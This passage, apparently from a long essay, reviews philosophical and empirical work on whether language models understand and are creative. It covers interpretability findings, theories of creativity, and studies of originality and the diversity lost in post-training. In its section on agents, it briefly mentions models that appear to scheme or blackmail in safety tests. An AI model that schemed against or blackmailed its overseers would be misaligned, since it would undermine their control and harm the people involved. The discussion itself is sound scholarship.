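Fedorenko's evidence doesn't rule out a model learning to reason from text. It is about which parts of an adult brain do what, while learning from text depends on what information the text contains and whether a network can extract it. People's reasoning affects what they write, so learning to reason can help a network predict their writing, whether or not it keeps the reasoning separate from grammar.

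Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body. One of their reasons is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, have bodies. This is weak support by itself, because all those agents are also made of cells, and Block's Martians show the danger of treating every feature we share as essential. A better reason is that acting on the world lets a learner test its guesses, which a base model can't do during training.

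### What a fluent explanation is evidence of

Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that if a person says certain things about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, you can infer that she has a working feel for the objects she is describing. She could recognise the same structure in a new setting, or remove one of its properties and have some idea of which facts would still hold. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "broken inference" for language models, because a model can produce the same sentences without these abilities.

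He attributes this to developers optimising models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. The abilities that best reveal understanding take a long time to show, are hard to score and appear in few examples. With people, you rarely have to check for these abilities separately, because hardly anyone learns to talk well about category theory without learning some of the mathematics.

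A little probability makes the argument more precise. Evidence changes the odds that someone understands a subject by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(good explanation | understands) / P(good explanation | doesn't understand)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a stranger understands category theory, which is odds of 1 to 9. People who understand it give a good explanation 90% of the time, and people who don't give one 1% of the time. A good explanation then multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability to 91%. Now suppose that a model could give a good explanation half the time without understanding the subject. A good explanation from the model multiplies the odds by only 1.8, which raises the probability from 10% to about 17%.

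These numbers are invented, but they show that Benson-Tilsen's point is about how much we can infer, not about what models lack. A good explanation from a model is still slight evidence that it understands. To learn more, we need a test that a system without understanding would probably fail, such as the ones he describes for category theory. His point also weakens confident denials that models understand. If models can succeed at a task in unfamiliar ways, they may also fail in unfamiliar ways, so a mistake that would expose a person's ignorance may reveal less about a model.

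The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a parallel argument about consciousness. When a person says she is in pain, her words are good evidence that she is, because we have no reason to think that something shaped her to produce the signs of pain without the feeling. But if developers build a system to imitate what conscious people say and do, the imitation explains the signs. Similarly, a harmless butterfly can have the colours of a poisonous one because those colours deceive birds. This weakens the evidence for consciousness without showing that the system isn't conscious. One reply is that copying the outward signs of something can produce the thing itself. The Othello network was trained only to imitate lists of moves, and it learned to track the board. But researchers knew what a representation of the board would look like, whereas they don't agree on what inside a system would show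 that it is conscious.

### Looking for understanding inside the network

If behaviour is poor evidence, we can examine the mechanism behind it. Beckmann and Queloz, two of the three researchers who re-examined the Manhattan taxi network, start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then look for three levels of this in what researchers have found inside networks:

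- With conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing.
- With state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things to facts about them and keeps track of changes, as the Othello network does with the board.
- With principled understanding, it has a rule that connects many facts.

Their example of the first level is a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and only weakly to similar things. When Anthropic's researchers held this pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

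Their example for the third level is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. The network was trained only on sums with their answers. At first it memorised them and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, so that storing many memorised answers increased the penalty.

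Researchers worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The number k sets how many times the angles go round the circle. If k is 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. If k is 40, 12 scores only −0.61, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.994. The network adds up the scores for five different values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five.

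No child learns to add this way, and the examples didn't show the method. Yet the network has a general rule that gives the right answer to sums it has never seen, which Block's lookup machine lacks. This is a good counterexample to the idea that only a human process can capture a principle. The network's grasp is extremely narrow, though. It can't use its rule to count change or tell the time, which many people would expect of someone who understands addition.

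Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical comparison with climate models. An expert can find jet streams in the numbers a climate model produces, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple, readable form and uses it to choose moves. That use does not by itself separate the network from a climate model, because altering the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. Evidence about mechanisms can establish that a network represents something and uses the representation. Whether this counts as understanding depends on the definition, and someone who agrees with Searle will not accept a definition based on connections alone.

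Their own conclusion about language models is mixed. They say a large model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general rules, and many of these run at the same time. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that handles the logic of simple arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to an argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions".

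People rely on shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because people can notice and override a shortcut, and want to explain many facts with a few principles. This overrates people, many of whom pass exams with a few memorised formulas. But the practical consequence for models seems right. The same network may use a general rule for one question and a shortcut for the next, so a single verdict on whether it understands will be misleading.

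Researchers can sometimes separate memorization from more general processing. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers removed the weights that matter only for particular inputs and kept those used across many. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

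## Does creativity depend on how a thing was made?

By the standard definition, a poem is creative if it is new and valuable, and a person or process is creative for producing such things. Someone could therefore believe that a language model understands nothing and still call one of its poems creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who defends this approach by writing that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". The approach suits research, since psychologists can show drawings to judges without finding out what the artists were thinking. It also lets us call a cave painting creative when we know nothing about the painter.

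However, whether a thing is new already depends on its history. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and both inventions were creative even though one came first. The philosopher Margaret Boden therefore requires only that an idea be new to its creator, not to the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If Newton had copied his calculus from Leibniz, he could have written exactly the same pages without being creative. Another philosopher, Maria Kronfeldner, explicitly requires that the creator didn't copy the idea, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by an originary idea. Applying this to a model's poem requires searching the training text, because no one can tell from the poem alone whether the model had seen it before.

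### Accidents, snowflakes and instructions

In an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, you knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas to make a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says you haven't been creative, because the picture was pure luck. A snowflake can also be new and beautiful, but few people would call it creative. Such cases persuade many philosophers that the standard definition needs a condition about process. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing is creative unless it came about in the right way. If you admired an arrangement of stones on a beach and then learned that the waves had left them there, you would probably stop calling it creative, though you might still find it lovely.

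A maker who leaves nothing to chance can also lack creativity. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard describes two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows the instructions in a library book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Only the second seems creative. Gaut explains the difference by arguing that a creative person can't know in advance both exactly what she will make and exactly how.

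Gaut's rule doesn't exclude a mechanical search, though. A chemist might test all 10,000 compounds in a storeroom, one after another, and find a new antibiotic. She knows what she will do each day but not what she will find, so she could count as creative under the rule, even though the search took only patience. The search seems uncreative because she had no reason to try one compound before another.

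Although a language model usually picks each word by a random draw, training has made sensible continuations far more likely than nonsense. A good sentence from a model is therefore not a lucky accident in Gaut's sense, unlike a good pattern made by spilled paint.

### Three ways to get a new idea

Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising, and she sorts creativity into three kinds according to the process that produces the surprise:

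- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules. English allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used this freedom to call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner".
- Transformational creativity changes the rules. Schoenberg wrote atonal music by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

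Whether an idea counts as exploration or transformation can depend on how we describe the rules. Boden counts non-Euclidean geometry as a transformation, because Lobachevsky and others dropped one of Euclid's axioms. But we could also say they were exploring the larger space of possible sets of axioms.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that systems built on language models can combine ideas and explore a conceptual space but can't yet transform one, because they choose every step using a model of human language and so stay within what people already think. But using a model of human language doesn't necessarily limit a system to existing ideas. Lobachevsky described a new geometry in human language, and a sentence that drops an axiom may be probable after a page of reasoning about why the axiom is troublesome. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that nobody knows how to test for transformational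 creativity systematically, since designing the test would require someone to have already thought of the new space. Only particular results could settle whether these systems are capable of it.

### Does the creator have to mean it?

The most common requirement for how a creative thing is made is agency, which usually means that the creator must make it intentionally. The argument is that "creative" is a term of praise, so it applies only to what someone did on purpose. For example, a snowboarder's tracks may form a lovely pattern when seen from above, but she deserves no praise for the pattern if she didn't know she was making it.

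Pearson and colleagues reply that calling someone creative means crediting them with an ability to make new and valuable things repeatedly, and not just at random. A single spill fails this test because it gives us no reason to think the clumsy visitor could produce another good painting, not because the visitor didn't intend it. A stated intention is good evidence of the ability, which is why intentions seem to matter, but there are other kinds of evidence. If a black box kept producing masterpieces, they would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about its aims.

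They build on an example from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. If you strum a guitar that someone has tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. The harmony is no accident, but the guitar doesn't intend it. Artists don't always know beforehand what they intend to make. Picasso reportedly said he had to begin drawing to know what he was going to draw.

The ability view explains the spilled paint well. Pearson and colleagues also appeal to the way people talk, but this evidence is weaker. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017 and has also spread in online news. But they admit that such a count includes uses by people who deny that AI is creative.

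Brainard requires more than an intention. Following the philosopher Gary Watson, she says that an action is fully someone's own only if it shows what they stand for. Her example is a sonnet in praise of cheese that ChatGPT wrote for her in 2023. She points out that nobody should conclude from it that ChatGPT loves cheese. But a songwriter can write a clever jingle for a cheese she dislikes. Brainard could answer that the jingle still shows what the songwriter values in her craft, such as a clean rhyme. A model with stable standards for its own writing would then seem to meet at least part of the condition.

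If ChatGPT isn't the sonnet's author, a person might be. Brainard cites the poet and programmer Allison Parrish, who credits her computer-generated poems only to herself, just as nobody credits a Jackson Pollock painting to Pollock and a paint can. But Pollock chose where to pour and Parrish writes her own programs, while someone who asks a chatbot for a sonnet about cheese chooses only the form and subject. Pearson and colleagues point out that neither the user nor the programmers of a large model can foresee what it will produce. Brainard agrees that none of these people seems responsible for the sonnet, and concludes that AI can create something without being creative.

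### Wanting to find out

Brainard adds that creativity requires curiosity. If a creative person doesn't know in advance what she will make, she learns something by making it. Brainard thinks it would be odd if this learning had nothing to do with the person's efforts, and concludes that being creative must involve wanting to find something out. A carpenter who improvises wants to see what she can build, while one who works from a book just wants to finish. Brainard argues that a chatbot pursues nothing unless someone tells it to, and that it doesn't matter to it whether it learns.

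But her two carpenters differ in both method and motive. Suppose the improvising carpenter was bored, and improvised only because she had lost the book and wanted to get paid. She might still invent a beautiful roof from scraps, and it would be strange to call the roof uncreative because she was bored.

Gaut similarly argues that creative people need not value the work for its own sake. Paul McCready, who won a prize for a human-powered aircraft in 1977, said he took up the problem because he needed the money to pay his debts. In one study, students wrote more creative story titles when researchers offered them a reward. Brainard could reply that McCready still wanted to find out how to make the machine fly, if only for the money. But if curiosity is only seeking the knowledge you need to reach a goal, it is less obvious that an AI system searching for a proof lacks it.

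Brainard also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. This is weak evidence, because post-training shapes what a chatbot writes about itself, and a model can misdescribe its own workings, as Claude did when it described adding by carrying the one.

### Judging and trying again

Amabile judges creativity by the product, but she also has an influential account of the process. Someone faced with a problem produces a possible response and evaluates it. If it isn't good enough, they try another or rethink the problem. This process is easier to check for than agency or curiosity because it doesn't require the creator to want or feel anything in particular.

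In *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, Ventura compares current generators with seven simple procedures, ranging from pure randomness through copying and generalising to a system that filters its results, draws on knowledge and perceives what it has made. He finds that current generators have no step for judging a finished work and discarding it if it is bad. Any judgement is built into the probabilities during training. He also argues that these systems are "by design" minimally creative, since training penalises them for departing from the examples. This is clearly right in one sense, because any probability a model gives to texts that nobody has written leaves less for the texts that people have written.

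Ventura's description fits a base model well, but not an agent, which is a system that runs a model repeatedly and lets it use tools. A programming agent can test its code and write something else if it fails, and Franceschelli and Musolesi count this loop as a real gain. Brainard noted that GPT-4 lacked the inner dialogue in which an artist weighs each new idea, but newer models write long reasoning traces before they answer, so this part of her case applies less to them.

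### Knowing what cheese tastes like

Creativity may also require the creator to have experienced what the work is about. Brainard takes up the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of El Greco, who painted unusually elongated figures. If an eye condition had kept him from seeing them as elongated, Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by what we see in the paintings. Similarly, Brainard says it would be a mistake to praise ChatGPT for a poem about cheese as we would praise someone who can taste cheese.

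This argument is about whom to praise. El Greco's paintings would be just as new and haunting if he had astigmatism. A condition on how a work was made is also more plausible for some works than for others. A memoir of grief by someone who has never lost anyone is a kind of fake, but a proof about prime numbers is no worse for the fact that nobody has sensory experience of them.

An author's experience may matter to readers even if creativity doesn't require it. Brainard quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who says that stories are about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. A reader who wants this from a story has a good reason to care who wrote it, however original the text is.

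### A gourd too big to use

Zappulli argues in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* that creativity requires a living body. He starts from a story in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, in which a man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. Huizi tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. Then he splits it to make a ladle, but it is too big to scoop anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

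Huizi could think only of the uses his society had taught him. In Zappulli's reading of the *Zhuangzi*, people can divide up the world in many ways, much as they can see different things in the same inkblot. He argues that creativity begins with seeing things in a new way, which takes a living creature that acts on the world, and that language models only recombine the tokens they already have.

The story doesn't support this conclusion very well. Huizi has already destroyed the gourd when Zhuangzi hears about it, so Zhuangzi has only a description. He does know from life what gourds and rivers are like, but people have also written down that gourds float and that boats are hollow. A network may also have internal categories that aren't made of the familiar tokens in its outputs, such as the Othello network's "mine" and "yours".

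Unlike text, a body also lets Zhuangzi try the vessel and watch it sink. But a robot could get this kind of feedback without being alive.

### Are models tied to their prompts?

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a philosophy paper from 2026, uses a different idea of creativity that goes back to Descartes. He thought that a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs, but that it could never arrange them to reply fittingly to whatever people said to it. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed this into what he calls the creative aspect of language use, which has three marks:

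- Speakers can produce an unlimited range of new sentences.
- Nothing in their surroundings fixes what they say.
- What they say is still appropriate to the situation.

Carchidi had earlier used the same three marks to compare language models with people in *Creative Minds Like Ours*. The 2026 paper contrasts these marks with productivity, the ability to make new structures by combining given elements according to some system. It accepts that models are remarkably productive, citing examples such as OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it denies that this productivity is creativity, because a model's behaviour is tied to its input, whereas a person's behaviour isn't tied to her surroundings.

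A woman sheltering from the rain with a friend might say that they should have taken the bus, or that her grandmother loved this weather, or nothing at all. Any of these would be fitting, but the rain doesn't determine which it will be. Chomsky used this point in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. If the woman mentions her grandmother, we can look for whatever reminded her, but then, as Chomsky put it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response".

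The paper argues that a language model is never free, whether it works well or badly by our standards. We know the stimulus beforehand because it is the prompt, and the model responds whenever it receives one and otherwise does nothing. On this account, its answers are appropriate only because people kept adjusting new models to suit their purposes. GPT-3.5, for example, scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

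This comparison tests people and models differently, because it concerns what the woman will say but only whether the model will respond. We can expect a model to respond to "write a story" without knowing what it will write, just as we can be fairly sure that a friend will answer a question without knowing what she will say. You could predict the model's exact words from its weights, the prompt and the random draws, but that is like predicting the woman's words from a complete description of her brain. The paper argues that even such a description wouldn't explain why her words were appropriate. Yet it also allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech, so the contrast may partly reflect how little we know about people.

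The paper's argument about who starts is stronger. People begin conversations and change the subject for no obvious reason, while a model does nothing until someone or something runs it. But this difference is partly due to how we use models. A base model can write from just a start-of-text marker, and a simple program could run it every hour.

Agents are therefore a harder case for the paper. It examines eighteen catalogued agent designs and finds that all of them serve human goals. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gathers information, acts and checks the results, but it starts with a user's request. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, people had to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a timer called a heartbeat prompted the agents to keep taking part. Moltbook had looked more like an exception because agents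 posted more than 120,000 times within days, on subjects that included unions and a religion called Crustafarianism.

These facts make Moltbook poor evidence that agents act independently of people, but they don't establish the general claim. A timer determines when an agent posts but not what it writes, just as an alarm clock wakes a person without determining what she says that day. Work that serves someone else's goal can also be creative, as some commissioned portraits are.

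It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. When models appear to scheme or blackmail in safety tests, the paper attributes the behaviour to the test environment. It reasonably adds that random behaviour wouldn't count against the claim either, since it need not be appropriate. But a critic can always trace an agent's behaviour back to the moment someone built it and set it running, and people don't start themselves either.

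By this definition, small talk is creative and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture isn't. The paper accepts this and says it is reviving an older idea of creativity instead of defending the everyday one. Its account is really a theory of freedom, and someone could agree with all of it and still call the disproof creative in the ordinary sense.

### Evolution as a creator

Evolution produced eyes and wings without any aim, curiosity or experience of its own. Boden has called it creative in recent work, and Pearson and colleagues say that people call it creative because of its long record of producing new things that work. Gaut disagrees about nature in general, saying that neither an oyster that makes a pearl nor a tree that grows an elegant canopy is creative.

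If evolution is creative and a snowflake isn't, the difference can't be agency, since neither has it. A more likely difference is that evolution keeps what works and builds on it, so an eye depends on a very long history of variations that succeeded or failed, while each snowflake forms afresh. On this view, creativity still depends on the process but doesn't require a mind. Reinforcement learning is similar, because a model's successful attempts change the weights that produce its later ones.

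Those who think creativity requires agency can reply that we admire what evolution made without praising evolution for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that religious people who praise the creativity of nature are praising a creator. The disagreement then seems to be mostly about what "creativity" means.

### Doing something creative and being creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi answer this question separately for two senses of creativity. In the functionalist sense, something is creative if people find it new, valuable and somewhat surprising. Shells, leaves and the work of AI agents can all qualify. In the ontological sense, creativity also depends on the process, the creator's character and motives, and the surrounding culture.

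Even in the functionalist sense, a step in making something can be creative when the result is not. For example, a chef might invent a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that, for creativity in the ontological sense, agents have gained two abilities that language models alone lacked. They can evaluate their work before returning it, and they can respond to a changing environment, including other agents. But agents still have no interest in a task for its own sake, no lasting change from experience, and no intentions of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi link all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, and suggest that intelligence may be enough to do something creative but not to be creative.

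Their graded view is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because we can check each condition separately. The link to consciousness is less convincing. For example, engineers could update an agent's weights after every task, which would change it lastingly whether or not it was conscious.

### Would fuller records help?

A base model might fail a condition for creativity even if it were trained on complete records of how people wrote, including every draft, keystroke and thought spoken aloud. In that case, the failure isn't due to the process missing from ordinary text.

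| Condition | Does a model trained only on finished text fail it? | Would complete records of writing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not copying | Sometimes | No, they would add more text to copy |
| A repeatable ability | On some tasks | Probably, where the steps are hard to learn from results |
| Judging and revising | Mostly | Yes, though feedback can also teach this |
| Agency | Probably | Not by themselves, since predicting people's aims differs from having aims |
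| Curiosity | Probably | No, training would have to reward finding things out |
| Starting without a prompt | In normal use | No, this depends on how people run the model |
| Lasting change from its own work | Yes, once training ends | No, this depends on whether training continues |
| Experience | Nobody knows | No, on most views |
| A living body | Yes | No |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. A model that predicts people's aims well enough might develop something like aims, and the complete records would give it more to learn from. Pictures and sensors could also supply some of what a body perceives, but writers' drafts lack that information too.

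The missing records matter most for the condition of judging and revising, but even there, training on them may not be enough, as the model trained on students' keystrokes showed.

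## How original is what language models write?

If models lack the search and revision behind good writing, we might expect their work to be less original than people's. Researchers have looked for signs of this in stories, poems, designs and lists of ideas. But a model's unoriginal work has at least five possible causes: the finished text it learned from, the next-token objective, post-training, the method used to sample each word, and the prompt. Most studies test chatbots, which combine all five, so the causes are hard to separate.

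### Bricks and unrelated words

Much of this research relies on two short tests. One is the Alternate Uses Task, in which the test-taker suggests unusual uses for an object such as a brick. People usually score the answers, so the results depend partly on the scorers' taste, as *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* points out.

In the other, the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A program estimates how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, and the average distance is the score. "Cat" and "thimble" would add more to the score than "cat" and "dog."

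Studies using these tests have reached conflicting conclusions. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4 was more original than 151 people on both tests. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people and found that some models beat the average person but fell well short of the most creative people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) suggests that such contradictions come from different methods.

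Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A large-scale comparison of divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, analysed word lists from 9,198 people and 215,542 responses from nine models. Both groups averaged about 79 out of 100, with people slightly higher, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and the models' from 70 to 85. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, the people's sample contained 577 different words and the models' only 181.

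The study's design explains part of this contrast. Each human list presumably came from a different person, while nine models produced all the other lists. One person who took the test thousands of times would also repeat herself and get similar scores, but that wouldn't mean she lacked the process behind a good list. The results show that thousands of people are more varied than nine models, not that a model is less inventive than a typical person. The difference in variety still matters if many people rely on the same few models.

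It is also unclear how much creativity the word test measures, because a program that picked words at random from a dictionary would often name unrelated things. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) argue in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that the test mainly captures novelty, and they use such a program as a baseline. When they also scored whether the words were appropriate, smaller models often scored as most creative, while more advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers. They suspect that training and post-training cause this shift, but they did not isolate the effect of either.

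Neither test says much about the missing process, since naming ten unrelated words takes no drafts and very little planning.

### The same ideas from different models

Homogenisation is the tendency of models' outputs to resemble each other more than people's do. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) measured how it has changed over time. The researchers tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, giving each one 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects. They used a program to convert each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the distance between the vectors for responses to the same prompt from different companies' models, where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction.

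For alternate uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and found a downward trend every time.

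Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that models are becoming less creative. But the distance would also fall if every model improved by learning to suggest the same inventive use for a shoe. The program treated each model's list of uses as one response, so similar layouts or lengths may have made the lists look more alike than their ideas were.

All these models first learned to predict huge amounts of text, so that training can't by itself explain why newer models are more alike than older ones. Patel and colleagues could not rule out several other explanations, including shared training data, similar training methods, and companies training their models on other models' outputs.

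Models' work also resembles other models' work more than it resembles people's. *Design Creativity Bench* (Dey, 2026) compared designs for screens and web pages made from the same instructions. The average difference was 0.592 between two models' designs and 0.764 between a model's design and a person's. When the same kind of page was needed for a different product, people changed their designs much more than models did (0.902 compared with 0.581). The best model met 99.2% of the stated requirements and people met 98.0%, so the similarity wasn't due to an inability to meet the requirements. These were the models' default designs, and other prompts might have produced more variety.

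Homogenisation can also spread to the people who use a chatbot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes an experiment at Penn State University that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns to suggest uses for objects and to write stories. Pairs of people thought of around 10 uses for each object, while human–AI pairs thought of around 12. The AI's ideas were also longer, at 13 words compared with three. The human–AI pairs seemed more original until the researchers accounted for the length of the ideas.

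The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the difference grew as the pairs kept working. People's own ideas, not counting their partners', were also more varied when they worked with another person than with the chatbot. One of the researchers, Clin Lai, suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was an AI. Another explanation is that the human pairs could draw on the memories of 136 different people, while the other 72 people all seem to have used the same chatbot. A fairer test of the chatbot as a creative partner would compare it with one person who worked with all 72.

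### Unusual words and good ideas

Other researchers measure originality by searching for a text's phrases in a large collection of existing writing. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, call their version the Creativity Index. For a minimum length L, they calculate:

L-uniqueness = words outside any matching phrase of L or more words / all words

They then add up the results for a range of lengths. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains six consecutive words that already appear on the web, and no other matches of five words or more. Its uniqueness is 0.4 for L = 5 and L = 6, because four of the ten words fall outside the match. For L = 7 it is 1. The index over these three lengths is 1.8, and a sentence without any matches would score 3.

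Lu and colleagues searched about 900 million web documents, leaving out copies and quotations of the human texts they were testing. Professional writers and historical figures scored on average 66.2% higher than models across novels, poems and speeches. Post-training with human ratings lowered models' scores by an average of 30.1%. The two averages cover different sets of models, but if both held for the same models, a rough estimate of the human lead before this training would be only about 16%.

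The human texts were also published books, popular poems and famous speeches, which had been revised and selected, while the models wrote a single draft. The remaining human lead could therefore come from revision, which would support the argument that models lack the processes that produced their training text. But it could equally come from comparing the models with unusually good writers.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that post-training had the opposite effect. They searched the models' own training data, and combined originality with quality, because nonsense is often original:

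novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

This formula gives a novelty of only 0.18 to a text that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality, but 0.5 to a text that scores 0.5 for both. The researchers compared only one base model, OLMo-7B, with its post-trained version on stories, lines of poetry and practical problems. Another model judged quality. Post-training raised both scores on all three tasks. For poetry, the share of five-word phrases that did not appear in the training data rose from 41% to 71%, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. The researchers suggest that their results differ from Lu and colleagues' because the two teams searched for matches in different places.

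Rare phrases are a poor guide to creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely, some from *New Yorker* fiction and some by models. The writers judged whether particular expressions made sense alone, fitted the context and seemed novel, and an expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. About 91% of the most unusual quarter of expressions did not count as creative. But the writers judged only about 7% of all the expressions they rated to be novel, so few expressions of any kind could count as creative, and unusual ones were more likely to than others.

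One expression the writers found creative was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", though its word sequences are quite ordinary. GPT-5 produced the much rarer "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", but it didn't fit its context. In passages by two Olmo models, rarer expressions were less likely to fit, while in the human passages rarity made no difference. A writer who rereads her work can delete a strange phrase that doesn't fit, so we would expect this pattern if the models lacked a step for judging what they had written. The models could also have been worse at choosing phrases in the first place.

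### Before and after post-training

*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people blame language models for dullness that post-training adds. Gwern says a bad story from a chatbot only sets a lower limit on what the underlying model can do. The best way to test whether post-training adds the dullness is to compare a base model with its post-trained versions, because they share their initial training.

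*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the base model of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 with post-trained versions. The researchers had each model respond to every prompt 16 times and estimated how many of the responses were clearly different. For story prompts, the estimate was about 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the post-trained models. But an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A post-trained model is therefore probably the better choice for someone who wants one story, but it may not be for someone who wants 16 different ones.

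This study also helps explain why post-training can make a model look both more and less original. On the story prompts, one post-trained model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was telling similar stories in different words. A search for copied phrases would miss this similarity, because a model that wrote the same unpublished story every time would still get a perfect score.

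Different kinds of post-training had very different effects. Averaged over 15 tasks, the models kept the following shares of the base model's variety of meaning:

| Training after the base model | Variety kept |
|---|---|
| Examples with reasoning traces, then preferences, then reinforcement learning | 38% |
| The same first step, then broader examples without traces, preferences and reinforcement learning | 34% |
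| Reinforcement learning alone | 93% |

In this family of models, the largest loss of variety came when the model learned from reasoning traces written by two other models. Training on more varied sources then restored some of the variety, but preference training removed much of it again. Reinforcement learning alone left the variety of the stories almost unchanged, but it didn't improve their quality either, probably because it didn't reward good stories.

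Some of the lost variety was also worthless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives less varied answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They could not make this correction for stories, which have no correct answers.

None of these figures compares the base model with people. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Narrative Flattening*, using a larger Olmo model with 32 billion weights. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had four versions of the model continue them. They measured how unevenly the topic moved from one sentence to the next. Text scores high if it stays on one subject for several sentences and then changes abruptly, and low if the topic moves by the same amount each time.

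The base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the real ones. The gap grew to 15% after the first stage of post-training and 22% by the end. Post-training also made the stories more neutral in emotion and more alike in style, whether they continued *New Yorker* fiction or amateur stories from a public website.

More than a third of the final gap in unevenness was therefore present before post-training. This part could come from learning to predict finished text, but the model's size and the word-sampling method could also contribute. The change from the base model to the next version is also hard to interpret, because the base model simply continued the story, while the later versions were instructed to continue it. A more uneven story isn't necessarily better, since the amateur stories scored slightly higher on this measure than the *New Yorker*'s.

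Changing the settings or the prompt afterwards doesn't easily restore what post-training removed. In the study of the smaller Olmo models, turning off the written reasoning barely changed the variety of answers, apart from a small increase for stories. Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the base model's temperature made its text more original at first, but quality then fell so much that overall novelty dropped. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on the word test. Asking models to answer as a creative genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie didn't help either, and an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that it lowered scores.

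### Learning a style from finished books

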